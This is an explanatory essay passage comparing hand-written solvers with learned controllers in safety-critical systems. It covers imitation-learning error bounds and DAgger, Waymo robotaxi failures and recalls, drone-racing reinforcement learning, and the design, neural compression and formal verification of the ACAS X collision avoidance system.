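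The large totals don't give a failure rate for unforeseen situations either, because the 15 million flight plans and 28 million flight hours consist mostly of ordinary operation. Calculating that rate would require counting all the unforeseen situations each program encountered, including those it handled well, which tend to go unnoticed. Airbus learned about the 2006 flight, on which its software coped with half an hour of false data, only after the accident in 2008.

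## What do learned controllers do outside their training data?

Step 3 of the argument is that learned controllers do badly in situations missing from their training data. One reason to expect this is that training adjusts a program until its errors on the training examples are small, but doesn't limit its errors elsewhere.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 6 metres to stop from 20 mph needs 24 metres from 40 mph. If a program is trained only on stops between those speeds and fits a straight line through the two ends, it predicts 15 metres at 30 mph, close to the true 13.5. At 70 mph it predicts 51 metres, but the car needs 73.5. This is an example of distribution shift, and the program's good score at the lower speeds would not reveal the problem. A hand-written formula would get 70 mph right, but it would be wrong on ice if its author had only thought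 about dry roads.

### How small errors compound

A controller can also cause distribution shift itself, because its actions affect the situations it encounters next. Suppose a lane-keeping program learns from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of what to do there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger.

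The standard result on this comes from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain it, a program copies an expert and chooses a different action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

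T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100. It guarantees nothing, because 100 is also the highest cost possible in 100 steps. If errors did not lead to further errors, the bound would be Tε, which is 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation of the square. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the program is completely lost from then on, it also loses all the remaining steps, so the expected loss is

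Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T

For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to about 37 lost steps. At an error rate of 0.001, the program loses about 5 steps out of 100 and 19 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

These are worst cases, in which the program never recovers. A driver who drifts 20 centimetres can usually steer back, and so can a program that has learned how.

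### Training on the controller's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to teach programs how to recover:

1. Train the program on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the program take control, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the right action.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

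For the resulting program, the bound on the extra loss over T steps is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step or so, u is about 1, and the bound for 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01 falls from 100 to about 1. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without extra assumptions, such as one about recovery.

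Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls off. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could calculate the exact consequences of each move. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the program that copied it never learned what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger fixed much of this by adding the positions where Mario got stuck to the training data.

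The language models tested on air traffic radio exchanges accumulated mistakes in the same way. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because the program learns by trial and error, training entirely in situations its own actions create. Neither method prepares a program for outside changes, such as a power cut or a closed road, unless the training includes them.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

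Driverless taxis provide the best public record of how partly learned controllers handle unusual conditions. They combine learned and hand-written programs, and their operators seldom reveal which part failed, so the record shows only how whole systems behave. Most of it concerns Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates in 15 US cities.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat junctions with dark lights as four-way stops, and sometimes to ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

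A January filing to the state's utilities regulator describes what went wrong (Waymo, 2026). The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Remote workers fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The cars drove on after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation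 fire.

The cars mostly drove well, but the process for handling uncertain situations was a weak point. It relied on the cars' requests for help arriving a few at a time, and a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send them at once. The British flight plan failure had a similar cause, because the backup could not help with a fault that affected both systems. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer.

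### School buses, floods and closed roads

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car move on.

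Waymo didn't say whether the new prediction method was learned, but the fault came from how it interacted with a feature that had been harmless before. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its investigation also covers a later incident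 on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a review does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

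Other recalls in 2026 involved situations that any driver would expect to meet eventually. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because, on faster roads, a car might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo issued a separate recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

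California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November after three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, but the department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

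Waymo first responded to the floods and the construction zones by limiting where and when its cars drove, while engineers worked on the software. It tightened the weather limits for the floods and restricted freeway driving for the construction zones. Parnas asks designers to document a program's domain of applicability, but Waymo was revising that domain after its cars had already gone outside it.

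This record supports step 3 only in part. Partly learned systems failed in unusual conditions, sometimes repeatedly and after a repair. But it doesn't show that they fail more often than other drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. The record also doesn't show that a purely hand-written driving program would have done better, because no such program carries the public on city streets at this scale.

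### Events too rare to learn from

In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and circles for another attempt. Tower controllers would like early warning, because a go-around upsets the spacing of other arrivals and departures. The European project SafeOPS built a prototype to test how well machine learning could predict go-arounds and how controllers might use the predictions. Its coordinator, Lukas Beller, says in CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* that go-arounds are so rare that it isn't easy even to measure how good the predictions are.

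Suppose, for illustration, that 3 landings in 1,000 end in a go-around, and that a program catches 80 percent of them but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal landings. In 100,000 landings, it would give 240 correct warnings for the 300 go-arounds and 997 false warnings for the 99,700 normal landings. About four out of five of its warnings would be false, even though it is right about 99 percent of normal landings.

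SafeOPS found that air traffic controllers could accept a program that fails to predict some go-arounds, as long as the predictions it does make carry 90 percent confidence. In the example, this would limit the program to about one false alarm in every 3,700 normal landings. Its designers could get closer to that rate by making it warn only in the clearest cases, but it would then miss more go-arounds.

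The rarity of go-arounds also makes testing difficult. A trial of 1,000 landings would contain about three, far too few to distinguish a program that catches 70 percent of them from one that catches 95 percent. A hand-written predictor would have the same problem, but it is worse for a learned one, which also needs examples for training.

### A learned controller that outlasted the solvers

The evidence so far has been mostly about failures. The best-known result in favor of learned controllers comes from drone racing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two solvers at flying a drone through a course of gates in order, as fast as possible.

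The first solver, Trajectory Tracking, takes hours to calculate the fastest possible flight before the race. During the race, it repeatedly calculates the commands that will keep the drone closest to that plan. The second, Contouring Control, follows a path but works out the timing as it flies. The learned controller is a small neural network trained in a simulator, with a reward for getting closer to the next gate and a penalty for collisions.

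All three relied on the same simple model of how a drone flies. The solvers used it in their calculations, and the network used it in training. The researchers tested them in three settings: a simulator using that simple model, a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and a real drone. Each simulator test had 50 random starting positions. The table gives the share of successful runs and the average lap time.

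| Test | Trajectory Tracking | Contouring Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The solvers were faster when their model was nearly right but failed much more often when it was wrong. We would expect the opposite from steps 3 and 4. In a later test with a more powerful drone, the network completed all 15 laps, including three on an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. It also beat three professional pilots.

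Song and colleagues looked for the reason in two further experiments. They first trained a network with the same goal as the Trajectory Tracking solver, which was to stay close to the planned flight. The network followed the plan less accurately than the solver did, and both failed in the realistic simulator, so learning was not the better method of optimisation. Next they trained two networks with the same algorithm, one to follow the plan and the other to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the plan-following network failed, but the other passed every gate because it had learned to stay further from the gates' edges.

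Their explanation is that the network had a better goal. The fastest flight uses the motors' full power, so a drone that falls slightly behind the plan has no spare power to catch up. A controller that only has to reach the next gate doesn't need to follow a plan and can continue from wherever the drone is. The solvers needed a plan because nobody knows how to solve the whole race quickly enough during flight.

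For safety-critical control, failures matter more than speed. In earlier work, researchers limited the thrust available to the Trajectory Tracking solver, and it then succeeded in every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. That is 14 percent slower than the network on the real drone, but an airline would gladly accept the difference. The comparison therefore shows that solvers can be fragile when their designers leave no margin, as with the 23-second delay in the worked example.

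A motion capture system in the hall also helped the network by giving it almost perfect information about the drone's position. Although the physics differed from its training, the task was the same, and the network never had to handle a missing gate or a person on the course.

### Training on randomised simulators

Domain randomisation can prepare a network for physics that nobody knows exactly by varying the simulator during training. Song and colleagues could vary the drone's drag and how much thrust each motor command produced. A network that has to fly thousands of slightly different simulated drones can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, and the real drone may fall within the range of variation.

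The method widens the training data to include conditions that would otherwise be distribution shift. But it wasn't essential in the drone experiments. The two networks that differed only in their goals were both trained without it, and the one that aimed for the gates still worked in the realistic simulator. The Delft experiments with faulty drone positions also suggest that the method isn't essential.

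Randomisation also depends on what engineers think to vary. An engineer who varies drag and thrust will get a network that tolerates unusual drag and thrust, but not necessarily a broken propeller. An engineer writing a solver's specification can leave out the same things.

Some researchers hope to cover a wider range of situations with less effort by starting from a large model already trained on a huge range of general data. The evidence from air traffic doesn't yet support this. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a tiny network at steering past other aircraft. However, GPT-2 is small for a language model, and the test measured skill at the practised task more than the ability to handle a new one.

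### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller may not be able to handle every input, so it would help to detect unfamiliar ones. Engineers have several ways to do this. The one that needs the least extra computation is to use the probabilities that a network already produces and flag an input when no option scores highly. Another is to train several networks on the same task and check whether they disagree. A third is to measure how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples.

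Using a network's own confidence score to detect unfamiliar inputs takes the least computation, but it has a weakness. A network trained to sort pictures into cars and trucks has to divide 100 percent between those two labels, so it may well give 98 percent to "truck" when the picture shows a horse. The score reflects where the input falls relative to the boundary between the two categories, not whether it belongs to either. Several networks can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they learned from the same data.

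A detector's errors are more dangerous when its confidence is high, because nothing then prompts the car to slow down, stop or call for help. Low confidence can trigger those responses, so the error may do no harm. The recalls seem to include both kinds of error. A car that slows before driving into a flood has presumably detected something, while one that enters a closed construction zone and continues "driving at speed", as NHTSA describes it, shows no outward sign of low confidence.

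Any detector also needs a threshold, and the same arithmetic applies as for go-arounds. If one input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, a detector that catches all of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop paying attention. If engineers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector will miss more of the real cases.

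A correct flag is useful only if it gets a sensible response, and in both Austin and San Francisco the help that the cars relied on failed. In Austin, the car stopped and sent the right question about the bus to a person, who answered it wrongly. In San Francisco, there were too many questions for the people available.

### Rare, recombined and unmodelled situations

"Novel" covers at least three kinds of situation, and the evidence differs for each.

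Rare situations are ones that designers know about but that seldom occur, such as floods and go-arounds. Most of the Waymo recalls involved situations of this kind. They are not strictly novel, because any driving test includes a stopped school bus or a closed lane. Learned and partly learned systems clearly have trouble with rare situations, and step 3 is strongest here. The known remedy is to collect or simulate more examples and test on them, but the school bus violations after the repair suggest that this can take more than one attempt. A written rule has an advantage in such cases because it needs no examples, only an author who thinks of the situation once and writes the rule correctly.

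A recombined situation contains familiar elements in an unfamiliar combination. In the San Francisco blackout, dark traffic signals were familiar, but not at hundreds of junctions on the same evening. Another such situation arose when a harmless old feature was combined with a new prediction method. Written programs have failed in recombined situations, as the British flight plan system did. Learned controllers have had mixed results, as in Aziz and Wei's tests on new route layouts. The evidence doesn't favour either kind of program for these situations.

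Unmodelled situations are ones that neither the designers nor the training data allowed for. The drone experiments come closest to testing these, because both the solvers' model and the network's training left out realistic aerodynamics. The network performed far better than the solvers, but the researchers knew about the missing effects and chose them for the test. The effects also changed only how the drone responded to its controls, so a controller that kept correcting its course had a fair chance. A situation that calls for a different goal, such as landing at once because people have walked onto the course, would be much harder. Landing does not serve the objective of a network rewarded for passing gates or a solver set to find the fastest lap.

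## Is the newest collision avoidance system a solver or a learned controller?

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, is neither clearly a solver nor clearly a learned controller. A computer calculated its advice from an explicit model, as a solver does, but did so before any aircraft took off. In flight, the equipment mostly looks up the advice in a table. Some journalists and engineers call this machine learning, and recorded traffic did influence the design.

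### Hand-written rules in TCAS II

TCAS II extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the lines bring them too close too soon, the program chooses an advisory in two steps, which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe:

1. It calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap.
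2. It tries the advisories in that direction and picks the mildest one that leaves a large enough gap.

Suppose the better direction is down and the required gap is 400 feet. If levelling off would not achieve that gap but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, the program does not command a descent at 2,500 feet a minute.

Many more rules cover sensor errors, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond.

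The rules are hard to change because they interact, so engineers must repeat extensive tests after even a small edit. The rules also produce many unnecessary alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that 51 percent of recorded US advisories involved aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically under visual procedures, which is normal and safe.

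### How a computer worked out the ACAS X table

The designers of ACAS X described the problem to a computer and had it work out the advice. Their description is a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, it has four parts:

- **States.** Five quantities describe an encounter: the height difference, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.
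- **Actions.** These are the possible advisories, including none.
- **Probabilities.** For each state and action, the model gives the chance of reaching every other state a second later. The intruder may accelerate up or down at random, and the pilot may respond quickly or slowly.
- **Costs.** A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

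The computer looks for the advice with the lowest expected total cost. The Bellman equation relates the cost of each state to the costs of the states that may follow it:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost of choosing action a. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum covers every possible s′.

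The equation can be solved even though J appears on both sides, because the time remaining always counts down. The computer starts at zero seconds, where the collision states are already known, and calculates J for one second remaining, then two seconds, and so on. This method is called dynamic programming. The encounter could unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, but the computer needs only about ten minutes because it doesn't have to list them.

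### One decision in numbers

In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reports an example from Michael Castle, an engineer advising the FAA, in which a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. Suppose that at the system's last chance to alert, the collision risk is 0.03 without an alert and 0.005 with one.

| Action | Expected collision cost | Alert cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
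| No alert | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Alert | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The alert has the lower total, so the system issues it. If the risks were 0.012 and 0.004, the totals would be 0.012 and 0.014, and the system would not alert, even though an alert would cut the risk by two-thirds. This is deliberate. Castle points out that a system that alerted all the time could in theory keep every aircraft apart, but nobody could fly with it.

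Suppose that one second earlier, if the system does not alert, there is a 40 percent chance of reaching the state in the table above and a 60 percent chance that the aircraft drift safely apart. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 0.015, or 0.006. Alerting at that point would have a cost of at least 0.01, so it is better to wait.

The optimised advice does contain delays like this. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher, because an early alert might send a pilot the wrong way. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, and that the TCAS rules don't include one.

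### What happens in flight

ACAS X estimates where the other aircraft is once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps several possible states, each weighted by its likelihood. It looks up the penalty for each advisory in every state, calculates each advisory's weighted average, and selects the advisory with the lowest one.

The program then applies a few hand-written adjustments for requirements that were hard to put into the model. For example, it penalizes "descend" when the aircraft is already low. When two equipped aircraft meet, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The receiving aircraft's program then adds a very large penalty to every advisory that would break this instruction.

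The finished system is therefore deterministic in the textbook sense, although its designers built it from probabilities. A lookup also takes little computing time, which avoids the unpredictable delays of a solver that searches during flight. But people can find the system's behavior hard to predict, as the experts' surprise at the delayed alerts suggests.

### Which side is it on?

The program that built the table is a solver, but like Aziz and Wei's learned network, it penalizes collisions instead of forbidding them. The network had to learn the consequences of its actions in a simulator, whereas dynamic programming calculates them from probabilities that people supplied.

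ACAS X also depends partly on recorded traffic, though it does not copy recorded decisions as imitation learning does. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain that engineers fitted statistical models of encounters to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental US. They used these models to generate test encounters, and spent 15 months adjusting the penalties and other settings until the results were satisfactory. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts.

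MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project description from a computing centre, says that ACAS X systems "use machine learning to optimize traffic alerts", while MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025), which developed much of ACAS X, calls it "AI-informed". Both descriptions are defensible if "machine learning" includes dynamic programming, but neither means that a neural network makes the decisions.

### Fewer alerts and lower risk, in simulation

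In the 2012 tests, the chance of a near collision was 4.8 percent of what it would have been with no system, compared with 9 percent for TCAS. ACAS X also issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall. Later estimates differ, including those from Aerospace America and the aviation news site The Air Current:

| Source | Collision risk compared with TCAS II | Alerts compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
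| Rosenkrans | 40–60% lower | 30–40% fewer |
| Aerospace America | 40% lower | no figure |
| The Air Current | 20% lower | 65% fewer nuisance alerts |

These figures cover different versions and probably different sets of encounters, so they don't show a trend. The most recent estimate has the smallest safety gain and the largest cut in alerts. We would expect that if the designers had given up some safety for fewer alerts, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

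The early results may also overstate the system's performance. The team repeatedly adjusted the system and retested it on the same four collections of encounters, so the reported scores come from encounters the team had already used to tune it. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team also tested the system in real flights, with 279 scripted encounters followed by a nine-month evaluation across the US. These flights revealed problems with alerts and tracking for the team to fix, but there were far too few flights to measure the rate of an event as rare as a collision.

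ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one category, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 38 percent more advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model did not explicitly include such approaches, which bring aircraft close together on purpose. The same kind of omission causes trouble for hand-written rules. A separate variant, ACAS Xo, now covers these approaches.

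On the other hand, the probabilities help when crews disobey, which the TCAS rules handled badly at Überlingen. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer found that an optimised system has a similar weakness if its model assumes that pilots always respond, so they gave the model a range of possible responses. Designers don't have to write a rule for each response, but they still have to anticipate disobedience and include it in the model.

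ACAS X should also be easier to correct. Aerospace America reports that engineers needed nearly 15 years to prove the TCAS correction safe and get it approved, whereas a desktop computer can produce a new ACAS X table in 10 to 15 minutes. The new table would still need testing, so the time saved would be less than the difference between these figures.

### What the proofs found

An expected cost is an average, so it can be low even when the advice is dangerous in individual encounters. Formal verification can check for such encounters, but *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* counts 29,212,664 regions between the table's grid points, too many to verify directly in combination with the aircraft's continuous motion.

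Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used the equations of motion to prove which positions are safe for each advisory, provided that the pilot follows it as the model assumes. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice, which proved parts of the table safe but also revealed counterexamples where ACAS X gave advice that the proof did not support.

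A counterexample may result from the table's design rather than a programming error. The table is designed to accept small risks to avoid alerts, so it will sometimes issue no alert where a proof would require action. But engineers need to know about each case to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The proofs also depend on assumptions. Early ones assumed that the other aircraft would keep a constant velocity, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends them to intruders that manoeuvre.

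### Replacing a table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also order turns. This requires seven quantities to describe an encounter, and the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, but older certified computers could handle only about 120 megabytes.

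Researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the solver's table of scores, which reduced the storage about 1,000-fold. The network's training data came from the solver's answers, not from human pilots or radar recordings.

When two advisories are almost equally good, a small error in their scores can change which one is chosen. Trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network chose the same advisory as the table in only 72 to 74 percent of the states where the table's advisory was a turn. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors likely to change which advisory scored best, and agreement rose to 90 to 94 percent. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, perhaps because it smoothed out jumps between grid points.

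A later design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time ranges. These networks became a standard test for researchers trying to prove properties of neural networks.

### The Reluplex proofs

Each of the 45 networks contains 300 units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

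*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids trying most combinations of ReLU cases. To prove that a network never makes a certain mistake, the program searches for an input that would cause it. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after repairing that unit several times. If it rules out every case, the network never makes the mistake.

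They tested ten properties, and six held for every network they checked. For example, none of 42 networks would report "clear of conflict" for certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property was that a network would never order a strong turn when the vertical separation was large, but the program ran out of time before it could prove or disprove this.

Reluplex also found a fault in one network. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and the other aircraft was far above or below, the network was supposed either to repeat that advice or to report that the conflict was over. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the table. The developers had seen signs of this in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

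These proofs show that a learned controller can be analysed, at least if it is small. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the proofs are not absolute. They also cover only one decision at a time, and a series of turns that are each reasonable can still end in a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the networks' advice and an intruder flying straight, then worked backwards from possible collisions to see whether that advice could lead to them. Their program usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

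Ordinary simulation could easily have missed some of these failures. In encounters where the vertical gap was closing, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million random trials. They proved safety for a version that rounds its inputs, but only for drone speeds of about 590 to 710 knots.

The networks also copy the table less accurately than their overall scores suggest. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five of the 45 networks. Those five matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of the states where it advised no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it ordered a turn. The tables in this test had several times as many grid points as the one Julian and colleagues described, so differences between versions may explain some of the mismatch.

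This is important evidence on step 3 of the argument. The training data covered the whole range of encounters in the model and included the solver's answers, yet the networks still made mistakes, so more complete data would not have been enough to guarantee safety.

Boniol and colleagues propose a way to shrink the table without approximating it. They turn it into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions and merge identical branches. The flowchart gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, but it stores only the winning advisory and leaves out the scores, which ACAS X needs to average over several possible positions of the other aircraft.

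### What approved equipment contains

Apart from test aircraft, airliners still rely on TCAS II. The Air Current reports that the FAA has yet to certify a commercial ACAS Xa unit, and AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* says that systems approved for European airspace "are not yet deployed". Bianco writes that airliners have carried ACAS X for years and that onboard versions compress the tables with neural networks, but neither claim is correct for ACAS Xa.

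The claim about neural networks applies to research, not to the approved design. Katz, Moss and colleagues, who include developers of ACAS X, describe its logic as a numeric table and mention neural compression only as an idea that "recent work has explored". Julian and colleagues say a conventional compression method was adequate for the ACAS Xa table. Boniol and colleagues describe the operational logic of even the drone version as certified lookup tables.

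It is easy to mistake ACAS Xu for a learned controller, because *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reported that the FAA was "exploring" its 45-network version, and many researchers have since published proofs about such networks. The networks they studied were early prototypes or simplified stand-ins. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calls its own examples "notional", and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the public versions as proofs of concept.

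ACAS X shows that regulators will approve a large table of advice that no person wrote, provided that engineers can explain how they produced it and test it thoroughly. It is not a precedent for letting a neural network command an airliner.

### Approval and the debate over a mandate

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The FAA begins formal research on ACAS X |
| September 2018 | US and European standards bodies complete the ACAS Xa standard |
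| 2020 | The FAA approves requirements for ACAS Xa equipment |
| November 2022 | The International Civil Aviation Organization adopts ACAS Xa |
| March 2025 | ACAS Xa gains approval for European airspace |
| March 2026 | The FAA opens certification for ACAS Xu equipment |

Approval does not require airlines to replace TCAS. Under current US rules, only entirely new aircraft designs will need ACAS Xa, so the system may not appear until 2035 to 2040, a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS told AIN.

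An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people and putting pressure on Congress to act sooner. TCAS warned the jet's crew of nearby traffic 19 seconds before impact, but it gives no climb or descend instructions below 1,000 feet. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. According to The Air Current, NTSB investigators calculated that ACAS X would have alerted the helicopter's pilots 73 seconds before the collision.

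The NTSB recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that already have to carry TCAS, and on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the helicopter version is ready. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa can give instructions at lower altitudes. ACAS Xa inherited its altitude limits from TCAS, whose designers chose them when transponders couldn't distinguish an aircraft in the air from one on the ground.

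Two bills in Congress deal with this differently. The Senate's ROTOR Act focuses on receivers for other aircraft's broadcast positions and calls for an FAA plan to introduce ACAS X. The House's ALERT Act would require these receivers on fewer aircraft and have a committee consider which additional aircraft need ACAS Xa. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. The House passed the ALERT Act in March, and the two chambers were still trying to reconcile the bills in June.

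### Whether pilots follow the advice

Better advice helps only if pilots follow it. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, 65 percent of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb and 70 percent with instructions to descend, and compliance drops near the ground. If one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and each decides independently, both would comply only about 46 percent of the time. The estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk 62-fold assumes that both crews respond.

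Some pilots who ignore an instruction can probably see the other aircraft and know they are safely apart, so compliance may be higher in real emergencies. Studies also suggest that pilots are more likely to respond when they receive fewer nuisance alerts. If so, ACAS X could improve safety by staying silent in harmless encounters as well as through its advice, but only airline service can show whether pilots will trust it more.

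## How can either kind be shown to be safe enough?

The ACAS Xa flight tests were far too short to measure how often the system would fail to prevent a collision. Engineers have the same problem with every program that should almost never fail, whether people wrote its rules or training produced them.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation regulators classify failures by the worst harm they could cause. A catastrophic failure is one that could destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. On an airliner, each such failure should occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

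Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system only just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. They don't consider the target unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems.

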